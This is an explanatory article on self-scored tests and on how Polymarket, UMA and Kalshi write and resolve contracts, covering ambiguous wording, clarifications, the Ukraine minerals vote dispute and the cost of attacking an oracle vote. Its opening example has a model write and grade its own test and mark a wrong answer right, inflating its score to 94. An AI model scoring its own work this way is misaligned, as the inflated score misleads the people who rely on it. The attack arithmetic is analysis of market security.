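# Risks of AI systems that write and adjudicate the tests they are scored on

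## The roles in a test, and how a prediction market fills them

A test of an AI system consists of a set of tasks, a rule that separates good answers from bad ones, and a person or program that applies the rule. For most of the field's history, people wrote the tasks, set the rule and applied it. A large language model, a program trained on text to produce text, can now do all three, which is attractive because human examiners are slow and expensive.

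A shop might test whether a language model can answer customers' questions about its returns policy. The staff give the model the policy and ask it to write 100 questions with reference answers. The same model answers the questions in a fresh session, then compares each answer with the reference in a third session and marks it right or wrong. It scores 94. One question is how long a customer has to return a coat. The reference answer is "30 days", and the model's answer is "30 days from delivery". The policy counts from the date of purchase, so the answer is wrong, but the same model that left the starting date out of the reference marked the answer right.

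Any test has three roles. The author writes the test, the taker answers it, and the judge decides the taker's score. In the shop's test, one model fills all three roles.

Prediction markets have the same roles and usually give them to different parties. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Somebody has to define what counts as the event, and somebody has to decide afterwards whether it occurred, with other people's money depending on the decision. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts daily volume on platforms such as Polymarket and Kalshi at more than $1 billion at times.

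### What a contract pays

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain bill becomes law by 30 June, and it trades at $0.30. Ana buys 1,000 "Yes" contracts for $300, and Ben buys 1,000 "No" contracts for $700. The market holds their combined $1,000 as collateral and pays all of it to whoever wins. Ana makes $700 if the bill passes by the deadline, and Ben makes $300 if it doesn't.

Traders often read the price as a probability. Kota (2026) explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* that they do so because anyone who thinks the event is more likely than the price implies has an incentive to buy. A trader who gives the bill a 40 percent chance expects to make ten cents on each contract bought at thirty cents.

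The resolution criteria are the written rules that define the event and name the sources that decide it. The resolution is the judge's decision, which determines who is paid. If the bill fails but the judge resolves the market to "Yes", Ana receives the $1,000 that should have gone to Ben. The mistake moves one dollar per contract from the traders who were right to the traders who were wrong, regardless of what either side paid.

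The contract therefore pays according to the judge's verdict. Let *e* be the probability that the event happens, *a* the chance that the judge resolves a non-event to "Yes", and *b* the chance that the judge resolves a real event to "No". A "Yes" contract is then worth *e*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *e*)*a*. With *e* at 0.30, *a* at 0.05 and *b* at 0.02, it is worth about $0.33, three cents more than if the judge made no mistakes. Late in a market's life, the chance of a mistaken resolution can account for nearly all of a contract's value. Liu and colleagues point out that once the true outcome is clear, losing contracts may trade close to zero. At two cents each, 100,000 of them cost $2,000, and they pay $100,000 if the market is resolved the wrong way.

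### How Polymarket resolves a market

Polymarket's contracts are programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Such a program can hold the collateral and pay it out automatically, but it cannot check for itself whether a bill passed. It needs an oracle, a person, vote or program that supplies the resolution. For most questions about events, Polymarket uses UMA, a protocol with its own token. UMA's oracle is "optimistic", which means it accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it within a set time.

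According to Polymarket Guide's *Oracles*, an in-house Markets Team creates the markets and writes their rules, which specify a source for the outcome, an end date and how edge cases are handled. Polymarket tells traders to read the rules before trading, because the title only describes the question and the rules determine how it resolves. After a market opens, the company can add a clarification to the market's rules, provided that it does not change the question's fundamental intent.

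When the outcome seems clear, a proposer submits an answer and posts a bond, typically $750 in a token pegged to the dollar. If the answer is correct and nobody disputes it, the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward. A proposer who submits a wrong answer loses the bond, and so does one who answers too early, even if the event later turns out as they expected.

A challenge period follows, normally two hours long. If nobody objects, the answer becomes final without a vote or further ruling. The period can also be longer or shorter. Risk Labs, which develops UMA, runs an automated review of proposals. According to UMA, a flagged proposal stays open to challenge until Risk Labs' reviewers end the extension, which has no fixed length. An unflagged sports result can settle after a minimum of perhaps 15 minutes.

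Anyone who objects posts a bond of the same size. After the first dispute, UMA opens a second request under the same rules, someone proposes an answer again, and the market ignores the first request. This reset is meant to stop one careless proposer or disputer from delaying the payout for days. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security firm's review of UMA's code, shows that the first request still goes to UMA's voters. Their vote on it does not affect how the market resolves.

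The bonds give outsiders a limited incentive to check other people's answers. A disputer who turns out to be right receives half of the proposer's bond, according to UMA, and one who turns out to be wrong loses their whole bond. With $750 bonds, a disputer stands to win $375 or lose $750, so one with no other stake should object only when more than two-thirds sure. But if a "Yes" would cost Ben $1,000 and nobody else will object, a challenge is worthwhile once he is about 35 percent sure the answer is false. Contract holders have the strongest motive to police a resolution, but their holdings also give them a motive to challenge correct answers.

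A second dispute sends the question to the holders of UMA's token. A debate of 24 to 48 hours comes first, and anyone can post evidence in UMA's channels on the chat service Discord. Holders who have staked their tokens (locked them up in order to vote) then vote in two stages, according to UMA. They commit secret votes during the first 24 hours and reveal them during the next 24. The secrecy is meant to stop lazy voters from copying others and dishonest voters from coordinating. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reports that a market on whether wallets attributed to Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor would show activity had reached final review this way in early December 2026, after traders challenged two "Yes" proposals.

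An answer wins when at least 65 percent of all staked tokens back it. If no answer reaches that threshold, the vote can continue in a later round. Voters who side with the minority or don't vote lose about 0.1 percent of their stake, a penalty known as slashing, and the lost tokens go to the majority. Polymarket says a disputed resolution takes four to six days in total.

The voters can also find that a proposal came too early, in which case the market stays open for a new one. Otherwise the result goes back to Polymarket, where each winning contract pays $1 and each losing contract pays nothing. If the result is "unknown", the payout is split evenly.

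UMA treats the answer that wins the vote as correct. It expects voters to choose the truth because the truth is the obvious Schelling point, an answer people converge on without consulting one another because each expects the others to pick it. This works well where the truth is obvious. But Liu and colleagues observe that when a vote is final, it defines the correct outcome, so a trader who thinks the voters were wrong has no independent check to turn to. UMA argues that a corrupted vote would lower the price of its token, and that the culprits would lose money because voters cannot withdraw their staked tokens for a week. Liu and colleagues reply that this loss is unrelated to what someone could gain from a particular market, and that it does not compensate anyone who was cheated.

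### Who may propose an answer

Most Polymarket markets now let only proposers on an approved list propose a resolution, according to Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist* and UMA's documentation. Polymarket nevertheless states that anyone can propose one.

UMA introduced the restriction in September 2025. According to UMA's *Managed Proposers*, a blockchain address needed at least 20 proposals in three months and an accuracy above 95 percent to get onto the first list. Only 37 addresses qualified, but they had made 96 percent of all proposals in that period. UMA then widened the list, to 177 addresses by November 2025. The current criteria in UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* are at least five proposals over six months and an accuracy still above 95 percent. Newcomers can build a record on markets that have no list. Risk Labs updates the list every month and may depart from its own criteria at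 its discretion.

UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports good early results, with incorrect proposals down 59 percent and disputes down 68 percent. The comparison covers only one month and comes from the organisation that made the change, and the mix of markets may also have shifted. Still, the declines are what one would expect if inexperienced proposers caused many of these problems. Anyone may still dispute an answer, as before.

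### How often answers draw a challenge

*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) gives the fullest count, reconstructing the history of Polymarket's resolutions from blockchain logs up to a fixed cut-off. The logs contained 185,550 questions, 159,447 proposed answers, 1,604 disputes and 159,133 settlements. That is about one dispute for every hundred proposals. Kota gives a similar figure for UMA, roughly 1.5 percent. UMA reports that 99.8 percent of requests now settle without going to dispute resolution, but this figure covers current traffic across the oracle, while Nechepurenko's covers years of Polymarket's history, so the two need not agree.

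The one percent figure measures how often proposed answers are challenged, and the error rate could be higher or lower. It could be lower because many disputes have little to do with what happened in the world. In the data that Liu and colleagues examined, more than half of the challenges arose because someone had proposed an answer before the time the rules specified. The error rate could be higher because a wrong answer that nobody notices within two hours settles as if it were right, without being counted as a challenge. The figure also counts every proposal equally, however much money is in the market. It does show that nearly all proposals settle unchallenged and that only a small share need the vote, which requires bonds and takes days.

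In the same logs, Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications of the rules by market creators, fewer than one for every hundred questions. He matched them to the requests they affected, and in 83 percent of these pairings the clarification came after the request was created but before the first proposed answer. UMA's requests are created with the market, so in most of these cases the test's author was adding to the rules while the takers were already trading.

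### Kalshi, where the exchange decides

Kalshi, an American exchange for event contracts regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, writes the rules of its markets and has its own staff resolve them. In Kota's account, an internal operations team checks each outcome against sources fixed in advance, such as government statistics, league results or regulatory announcements, and an Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases. Outsiders do not propose outcomes, and token holders do not vote on them.

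Resolution by the operator is quick and makes clear who is responsible for a decision. However, traders must trust a single company, and that company must attend to every market. Liu and colleagues rate resolution by an operator as protection against both honest mistakes and manipulation, which holds as long as the operator is competent and honest. Kalshi combines the roles of author and judge and keeps the taker separate. Polymarket does the same on its separate American site, where, according to Polymarket Guide, the Markets Team writes the rules and decides whether an outcome has met them.

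### Polymarket's new contracts

Polymarket now has a second version of its market contracts alongside the first, but it still names UMA as the resolver of markets about events on its international site. It also still sends a question to UMA's voters if it is disputed a second time. The code that OpenZeppelin audited in July 2026 connects the new contracts to UMA's existing process of proposal, dispute and vote, although Polymarket's developer notes list a proposal window for its "v2 oracle" separately from UMA's.

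A contract owned by UMA now sits between Polymarket's markets and the oracle, and it records an outcome only after an authorised resolver has settled the request. Administrators can change the bond, the challenge period and the list of proposers for an individual market. The code sets no limit on how long a market may go unresolved. OpenZeppelin assumed that all these privileged parties were honest and excluded their possible misconduct from its audit.

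OpenZeppelin also mentions a function that lets a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator bypass the vote and resolve a market directly. It does so when discussing markets that a technical fault has cut off from UMA. Polymarket's *Get resolution state*, a reference page for programmers, lists three kinds of reporter that may have resolved a market: UMA, Chainlink and "EOA". The page does not define "EOA", but on blockchains of this type it normally stands for an externally owned account, an ordinary wallet controlled by whoever has its key. Nechepurenko warns against inferring from such a function that Polymarket overrides votes, since a manual-resolution function in a program's source shows only what its owner could do. Token holders usually decide disputed markets, but the code does not restrict the decision to them.

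Chainlink, the other named reporter, supplies price data to blockchains and handles markets such as whether bitcoin will rise or fall over a given hour. The contract compares an average price at the start with an average at the end, and resolves to "Up" if the second is equal or higher. Nobody has to propose an answer or interpret a rule. Most questions can't be settled by comparing two numbers, so they go to UMA.

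The shop's test of its returns assistant has no one in Ben's role. When the model passes a wrong answer, no second party loses a dollar per contract and so has a reason to look for the error before the score becomes final. The shop bears the cost later, when a customer brings back a coat on the thirty-second day.

| | Polymarket (international site) | Kalshi | Self-scored AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
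| Author | Polymarket's Markets Team | The exchange | The model |
| Taker | Traders | Traders | The model |
| Judge | The proposer, if nobody objects; UMA token holders after a second dispute; a Chainlink price comparison for up-or-down markets | The exchange's operations team | The model |
| Evidence | The source named in the rules, and whatever people post during the debate | The source fixed in advance | The model's own reference answers |
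| Appeal | A challenge backed by a bond, then the vote | Outcome Review Committee, for ambiguous cases | None, unless the operator adds one |

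## Ambiguous contract wording and the disputes it caused

The shop's reference answer, "30 days", left out the date on which the 30 days start. Prediction-market rules have similar gaps. Traders often discover them only when something happens that the rule's author did not foresee, and by then each side has bet money on its own reading.

### Two named sources that disagree

Venezuela held a presidential election on 28 July 2024. Polymarket's market on the winner named "official information from Venezuela" as its primary source and added that "a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice". The government declared that the incumbent, Nicolás Maduro, had won. The opposition released figures showing a victory for Edmundo González, and international observers alleged fraud.

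"Primary" suggests that the official result comes first and that press reports matter only if there is none, which would make Maduro the winner. "Will also suffice" suggests that either source is enough, and credible reporting favoured González. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, a forum post written during the dispute, favours resolving the market for Maduro but does not call the rule clear. The meaning of "official" was also disputable, since Venezuela's National Assembly had refused to accept the electoral council's result in 2018.

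Maduro's contracts traded as high as 84 cents but later fell to 63 cents, probably because the United States government, which is not an official Venezuelan source, said his opponent had won. On 5 August they stood at 57 cents. The next day, with $6.15 million bet, the market resolved to González, which put credible reporting above the source that the rule called primary. Some participants complained that their money had been stolen, according to *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an article from a16z crypto, the crypto arm of a venture capital firm.

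Two other forecasting platforms worded the question differently. One Manifold market was to resolve to whichever candidate the electoral council declared the winner. Metaculus named the council's official results "or other credible sources" and resolved to Maduro. Manifold's wording was the clearest of the three, but it would have paid out on a faked count, because a precise rule settles which source decides the question without ensuring that the source is accurate.

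### An everyday word with no definition

In 2025, traders put more than $200 million through a Polymarket market called "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" During the period it covered, Ukraine's president attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The dispute was over whether this outfit, which everyone could see, counted as a "suit".

Supporters of "Yes" could point to the BBC, the *New York Post* and other outlets, which, according to a16z crypto, called the outfit a suit. Opponents replied that it lacked traditional elements such as a matching set or a tie (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*). Proposers submitted both answers and traders challenged both. UMA's voters then chose "No". Losing traders blamed subjective judgement and concentrated voting power, while UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected claims of manipulation.

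The contract's author could have avoided most of the dispute by defining a suit as a jacket and trousers of the same cloth, or by naming three newspapers and counting how many used the word. Either test might have seemed pedantic in May, when the market opened.

The word "performance" caused the same trouble in February 2026, when the rapper Cardi B danced on stage at the Super Bowl. Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) reports that Polymarket counted her appearance as a performance, while Kalshi avoided the question and essentially gave refunds. Kalshi's solution is close to annulment, which means cancelling a question because its criteria cannot yield a fair answer. A refund is tolerable for someone with a position in one market, but much worse for someone who held "Yes" on Kalshi to offset a "No" on Polymarket. The "No" lost, and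 the "Yes" that should have covered the loss was only refunded.

### A source that reports late, and one that can change its answer

A contract on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end paid out based on the date the Office of Personnel Management's website showed the shutdown as over. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency did not update its site until 13 November, for reasons that a16z crypto calls unclear, so traders who had picked the 12th lost.

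In ordinary speech, the shutdown ended with the signature, but under the contract it ended when the website was updated. The judge had little room for interpretation because the rule named the website, so the traders' complaint is with the contract's author, who replaced the event they thought they were forecasting with one agency's report of it. A rule based on the end date given on the website, regardless of when it was posted, might have kept the same source and avoided the delay.

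Polymarket's contract on the wallets attributed to Bitcoin's inventor has a different weakness, which is its reliance on labels that a private company can change. A transaction counts only if it leaves a wallet that the company, Arkham, identifies as Satoshi Nakamoto's. EconoTimes reports that the transaction becomes ineligible if Arkham removes the label or names another owner, on its website or its X account. The blockchain records the time and amount, but the ownership is Arkham's opinion, which Arkham can revise after the coins have moved. The movement might itself prompt the revision, since activity in a wallet unused for years is a reason to ask who controls it. If Arkham closes down permanently, the rules substitute a consensus of credible sources. On 6 December 2026 the market was still in final review, and its observation period was due to run until the end of the month.

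### An event that becomes public after the deadline

Strategy, a company known for its large bitcoin holdings, sold 32 bitcoin in May 2026. Polymarket had a contract on whether it would "sell any bitcoin before May 31", as The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) worded it. The company sold before the deadline but disclosed the sale only afterwards, in a regulatory filing.

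The answer is "Yes" if only the date of the sale matters, but "No" if the sale also had to be public by the deadline. UMA's voters chose "No" in June. Traders sued Polymarket over the ruling, according to a July 2026 Decrypt article that Liu and colleagues cite.

The plain meaning of "sell" supports "Yes". The argument for "No" is practical, since a market that waits for late disclosures has no obvious closing date. But a rule based on disclosure also lets the company influence the result by choosing when to file. Two deadlines would have dealt with both problems, one for the sale and a later one for evidence of it to appear.

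### A qualifying adjective

By mid-June 2026, traders had traded more than $345 million in Polymarket contracts on whether and when the United States and Iran would sign a peace deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). The most contested contract required a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June. Its rule, reproduced in Accrue's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by...?*, accepted any agreement stating outright that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease". It excluded deals that were "explicitly temporary" or that failed to end the fighting "on a lasting basis".

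Both governments announced an agreement just before the deadline, and someone proposed "Yes" that Sunday night. According to 杨's *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, written for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, supporters of "Yes" cited Pakistan's prime minister, who had described the deal as an immediate and permanent end to military operations. Their opponents answered that nobody had signed anything and the deal reopened the Strait of Hormuz for only 60 days. It also left Iran's nuclear programme and the sanctions to further talks. On 17 June, during the vote, Trump called the agreement "a memorandum of understanding" and said that if he didn't like it, "we'll go back to shooting at them".

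The Block reported that more than 99 percent of the voting power had backed "Yes" at that point, and the market resolved to "Yes". NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* (2026) reports that almost $480 million was bet on the question in total and that a group of losing traders plans to go to court. They argue that the memorandum only commits the parties to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days, and that the formal signing took place on 17 June, two days late.

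Polymarket defined the adjective in this contract, which it had not done for "suit", but the definition was still ambiguous. An agreement qualifies if it indicates that hostilities "have ended", with no stated minimum for how long the peace must last, but the exclusion requires an end "on a lasting basis". A deal that stops the fighting at once and leaves the final terms to later talks meets the first condition and arguably fails the second.

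The "No" on Strategy and the "Yes" on Iran are both consistent with judging a market by what was public at its deadline. No bitcoin sale was public by 31 May, and both governments had announced a deal by 15 June. If that is the principle, it should be written into the rules before trading opens.

### What an unclear rule does to the price

The price of an ambiguous contract depends partly on how traders expect the judge to read it. Let *q* be the chance that the judge adopts the broader of two readings, *B* the chance that the event happens on that reading, and *N* the chance that it happens on the narrower one. A "Yes" contract is then worth *qB* + (1 − *q*)*N*. Once the Iran deadline had passed, traders knew nearly all the relevant facts, so *B* was close to 1, *N* was close to 0, and the contract was worth about *q*. Trading continued during the dispute (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket’s $354M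 Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*), so people could bet on how UMA's voters would read the rule.

Ambiguous wording also distorts measurements of forecasting skill. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes an earlier market about Iran, with a deadline of 30 April, in which the price of "Yes" fell almost to zero. Traders broadly agreed that an operation to rescue the crew of an F-15E did not meet the criteria, but the market then resolved to "Yes". A standard statistical test of trading skill classed the people who had bought "No" as "unskilled losers", although they had responded sensibly to public information about an unclear criterion. An AI system can likewise lose marks on an ambiguous test after responding sensibly.

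More careful judging does not solve this problem. Liu and colleagues designed a voting system that makes manipulation unprofitable, but they guarantee this only for markets with a well-defined correct outcome. When a contract's terms permit several answers, no one can say which voters were wrong, so there are no grounds for taking their stake.

How much ambiguity matters depends on how often it occurs. The forum post on Venezuela compares an ambiguous market to a security that tracks Google's share price 95 percent of the time and the number of hairs on its chief executive's head the other 5 percent. Commenters replied that Polymarket has perhaps three to ten ambiguous resolutions a year among more than a thousand markets, and that traders can price in the risk. The post counters that ambiguity is most likely in controversial events, where people most need a trustworthy answer.

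Later dispute figures give the rejoinder some support. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) covers 529,408 Polymarket markets with visible dispute histories. Traders challenged 0.31 percent of them, a lower rate than Nechepurenko found over an earlier period, but the challenged markets accounted for 8.6 percent of the trading volume. Part of that gap may exist because busy markets attract more scrutiny, or because disputes themselves generate trading.

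Questions about AI may be more ambiguous than most. In the same discussion, one commenter guessed that a third of the AI questions on Metaculus and two-thirds of those on Manifold were significantly ambiguous. The commenter wrote that most questions about benchmark scores do not specify whether a model may search the web or take a majority vote over many attempts.

### Clarifications

Polymarket issues a clarification when a gap in a question's wording is discovered after trading has opened. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications, affecting 1,350 questions, up to the end of November 2025. Most came before anyone had proposed an answer, but in some of the 1,711 pairings of a clarification with an oracle request, the clarification came afterward.

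The clarification came while a first proposal was open to challenge in 17 pairings, after a second proposal in 60, and after the oracle settled that request in 51. Nechepurenko stresses that these figures show only the order of events. They do not show that anybody changed a settled result.

A clarification is useful because it settles which question traders and voters are answering. It is also a hazard, because it moves money between people who have already traded. Suppose traders in the Iran market had thought the two readings equally likely, and had put the chance of a qualifying deal at 90 percent on the broad reading and 20 percent on the narrow one. A "Yes" contract would have been worth 55 cents. A clarification in favour of the broad reading would have raised it to 90 cents, and one in favour of the narrow reading would have cut it to 20. A holder of 1,000 "Yes" contracts would have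 gained or lost $350 even though nothing had changed between the two countries.

Whoever writes the clarification may know which side it will benefit, and anyone who sees the text early can trade on it. Polymarket's promise not to change a question's fundamental intent offers limited protection when traders dispute that intent.

Liu and colleagues list timely clarifications among the ways to reduce ambiguity before settlement, but a16z crypto objects that "changing rules mid-flight violates the basic compact between platform and participant". Whether a clarification changes the rules depends on whether the original rule already had a settled meaning. If it did, the clarification only states that meaning; otherwise, whoever writes it is choosing a winner, and the choice becomes harder to defend as more money enters the market and more news comes out.

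Some precautions would reduce the hazard. Nechepurenko recommends keeping every version of a rule with an exact timestamp and stating in advance whether a change applies to past events. A commenter on the Venezuela post suggested publishing a standing note after each controversy to explain how similar cases will be treated in future markets unless their rules specify otherwise. If the note applied only to new markets, it would not affect existing positions.

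The shop faces the same choice if its staff notice the missing date after the model has answered. They can change the reference to "30 days from purchase", which corrects the test and lowers the score, or to "about 30 days", which also counts as a clarification but leaves the score at 94.

### Does bad wording cause disputes?

Wording mattered in the cases above, but those cases became famous because people could argue about the words, so they are weak evidence about disputes in general.

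Ambiguous wording is unlikely to explain nearly all the disputes that reach a vote. Liu and colleagues sorted 3,323 UMA votes by their final decision. Voters found the proposal premature in 1,792 of them (54 percent) and decided "Yes" in 823, "No" in 640 and "unknown" in 68. These counts do not give the share of disputes that wording caused, because an unclear rule about when a market can be decided may lie behind some of the premature proposals, and some of the "Yes" and "No" cases must have been simple mistakes of fact.

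Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could predict which Polymarket events traders would dispute. They gave four models twelve worked examples, then the rules and dates of 1,098 events, half of which traders had disputed. Guessing would score 50 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 57, DeepSeek-V3.1 54, Qwen-Max 47 and GPT-4o 40. They conclude that disputes arise mainly from developments in the world, such as conflicting reports and slow official confirmation, and that the clarity of the rules is not decisive.

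Their data do not support quite so strong a conclusion. Random guessing on 1,098 events would normally score within about three points of 50 percent, so GPT-4o's 40 percent is far too low to be chance. Reversing all its answers would have scored 60 percent, higher than any of the four models. Nobody could have known beforehand to reverse them, but the result suggests that the rules contained some information about disputes, which GPT-4o interpreted backwards.

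The target was also hard to predict. If premature proposals made up 54 percent of these disputes too, and nothing in the rules indicated them, a perfect detector of ambiguous wording would have missed those disputes and scored about 73 percent. The models are also old by late-2026 standards.

*Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, published in the Free Systems newsletter, reports a better result with a different method. The researchers used a sample of 10,000 contracts from Polymarket and Kalshi, weighted towards disputed ones. GPT-4.1 graded each contract's rules from 0 to 3 on ten possible flaws, with 3 for severe ambiguity. The researchers then trained a conventional statistical model to predict disputes from the ten grades. They excluded disputes over premature proposals, which removed many of the disputes that wording could not be expected to predict.

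Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, the trained model picked the disputed one about three times in four. Contracts with the worst grade, CCC, were 3.4 times as likely to end in dispute as those graded A. The strongest warning signs were a vaguely defined core question, uncertainty about which person or organisation counted, and no identified source.

The newsletter acknowledges that GPT-4.1 may already have known about some of the disputes, since the sample included cases as famous as Zelensky's suit. The researchers plan to repeat the test on contracts that have not yet resolved. The newsletter also acknowledges that it is uncertain whether ambiguous wording caused the disputes, because an event that is hard to judge is probably also hard to write a rule for.

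Mahrous gets a similar result from a much larger sample without asking a language model to grade anything. Using only what was available when a market opened, including its topic and source, a statistical model ranked a disputed market above an undisputed one 78 percent of the time. Dispute rates varied widely with the source that the rules named:

| Source for the resolution | Markets | Share disputed |
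|---|---|---|
| Price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Official sports result | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| Market description alone | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment references, such as box-office trackers | 475 | 3.79% |

The last row is based on only 18 disputes. The rows also cover different subjects, so Mahrous compared each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty in the rules was associated with 23 percent higher odds of a dispute.

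Markets with at least one clause for unusual cases had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute, but among those markets, fuller coverage of such cases went with much lower odds. Mahrous suggests that authors add these clauses when they expect trouble. A single clause therefore marks a risky subject, and better-drafted contracts on risky subjects run into fewer disputes. This pattern is the reverse causation raised as a concern in the newsletter.

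The studies make it likely that unclear rules raise the risk of a dispute, though none of them varied a contract's wording and observed the result. Mahrous suggests field experiments that would do so. The model's scores can give a platform some help in choosing which drafts to reread. In a typical batch of 10,000 markets, about 31 would end in dispute. If reviewers reread the 500 that the model ranked as riskiest, they would see eight or nine of those 31, along with more than 490 contracts that would not be disputed.

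## Attacks on the vote and on the evidence

Even a clearly worded contract can pay the wrong side if somebody interferes with its resolution. An attacker can try to control the vote. An attacker can also alter the website, map or instrument used to settle the contract, so that honest voters reach a false answer. Polymarket users accused a large token holder of capturing a vote in March 2025. In April 2026, France's weather agency complained to police that someone had tampered with a temperature sensor used to settle Polymarket bets.

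### The Ukraine minerals market

In early 2025 the United States was seeking access to Ukraine's minerals. Polymarket opened a market titled "Ukraine agrees to Trump mineral deal before April?", and traders traded about $7 million on it. In late March, Trump said he expected to sign a deal soon, but the two governments had not announced one. Someone proposed "Yes" as the outcome anyway. Traders challenged the proposal, and the question went to UMA's voters.

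Between 24 and 25 March the price of "Yes" rose from 9 percent to 100, according to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution* (2025). Traders may simply have been reacting as UMA's voters revealed their secret votes. *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* (2025) summarises an account by a user on X, who wrote that the voters had already committed their votes when Polymarket issued a clarification that the market was not ready to resolve. The voters still revealed "Yes". CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reports that Polymarket finalised the result on 25 March.

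On 26 March, the crypto news account Wu Blockchain alleged that one holder had cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, about 25 percent of the vote. *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) reports that Polymarket told users on Discord that the market had resolved "against the expectations of our users and our clarification". Polymarket refused refunds, saying this was not a "market failure". Devor (2026), in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, describes another case in which Polymarket did refund traders because it disagreed with UMA's vote.

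### An attack, or voters protecting their rewards?

A token holder who had bet on "Yes" is accused of voting to avoid a loss. Suspicion fell on the wallet BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million tokens and was among the five largest stakers. It may have been one of the three accounts in Wu Blockchain's allegation.

The wallet's history does not look like preparation for this market. According to *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities*, its owner began buying tokens more than a year earlier, before Trump won the election. A holding of that size would have cost over $2 million, and the market's biggest winner made only about $55,000. The visible profits are small for such an expensive plan, although an attacker could have split the winnings among many accounts and kept the tokens for later votes.

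The user on X instead blamed extreme negligence by Polymarket and UMA. According to the user, the large voters were the ones who take part in nearly every dispute, and they had already committed to "Yes" when the clarification appeared. By then they could no longer change their answer, only reveal or withhold it.

A voter who withholds is treated as having missed the vote, and so loses 0.1 percent of their stake and forgoes a share of the tokens taken from the losing side. If enough large voters had withheld, "Yes" would have fallen short of the 65 percent it needed, and the vote would have moved to another round, where they could have followed the clarification. But anyone who withheld alone would have paid the penalty without changing the result, so a voter with no bet in the market had no reason to do it. For a holder of 5 million tokens, the penalty was about $7,500, based on the price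 of roughly $1.50 per token implied by BornTooLate.eth's holding.

This explains why the voters revealed "Yes" but not why they committed to it when there was no deal. Perhaps some read "agrees" more loosely than "signs", or expected the other large voters to read it that way.

The voting record can settle part of the argument, because the blockchain shows how each address voted, with how many tokens and when. Anyone can check whether three addresses cast 5 million tokens, whether they committed before the clarification and how regularly they had voted in the past. The record can't show why someone voted, or reveal a bet placed through an account that nobody has linked to the voter, and it may not show whether one person owned all three addresses.

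The alleged attacker also could not have reached the 65 percent threshold alone. A holder with 25 percent needed others with at least 40 percent to vote "Yes" too. Those voters may have been accomplices, but they may equally have been responding to the same penalties. On the public evidence, rewards explain the result at least as well as a planned attack does. More than a year later, The Block's *Polymarket probes suspected private key compromise of internal top-up wallet on Polygon* still described the attack as alleged.

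### What a false resolution pays and what it costs

The size of the penalty matters for any future attack. Liu and colleagues call a market economically secure if any group able to force a false result would lose at least as much as it stood to gain. Let *π* be the gain, *α* the share of the voting stake needed to control the result, and *W* the total stake that the voters could lose. The group must control at least *αW*, so the market is secure if *αW* ≥ *π*, or *W* ≥ *π*/*α*.

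Suppose an attacker buys 1,000,000 losing shares at $0.05 each, for $50,000. If the vote flips, the shares pay $1,000,000, a profit of $950,000. With *α* at 0.65, about $1.46 million of stake would have to be at risk to make the attack unprofitable.

UMA's voting tokens appear to be worth more than enough to cover the $950,000. If 5 million tokens were a quarter of the vote in March 2025, about 20 million tokens voted. At Devor's May 2026 price of $0.51, 20 million tokens are worth $10.2 million, and 65 percent of them are worth $6.6 million. That would cover the $950,000 about seven times if the attackers stood to lose all of it.

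They stand to lose far less, since slashing takes only 0.1 percent. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, the documentation for its voting system, UMA set this rate at the system's launch in 2023 and can change it. Suppose the attacker holds 7 million of the 20 million tokens and needs holders of another 6 million to vote the same way, whether from confusion, persuasion or bribery. Leaving bribes aside, the results are:

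| | Vote flipped | Vote not flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Profit or loss on the shares | +$950,000 | −$50,000 |
| Tokens gained or lost through slashing | about +$1,900 | about −$3,600 |
| Total | about +$951,900 | about −$53,600 |

Without slashing, the attack would be worth trying if its chance of success were above 5 percent. Slashing raises that threshold to about 5.3 percent. If the attack succeeds, the attacker also receives a share of the honest voters' tokens.

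To take $950,000 from the 13 million tokens that flipped the vote, UMA would have to slash them by about 14 percent, more than 140 times the present rate. It would also have to slash the winning side, which it never does.

In most disputes, the stake is large enough to deter an attack if the rules put it at risk. Liu and colleagues compared the stake available to UMA with the value of all open positions in 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets. In 24 of them, less than 1 percent, the stake was too small to deter an attack even if the attackers forfeited everything they used. The value of all open positions is a cautious upper limit on the gain from attacking one market, since few attackers could buy every losing share. However, voters can use the same tokens on several questions in one round, so a group that controls the vote can combine the gains from flipping several markets while risking its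 stake only once.

### When the majority is wrong

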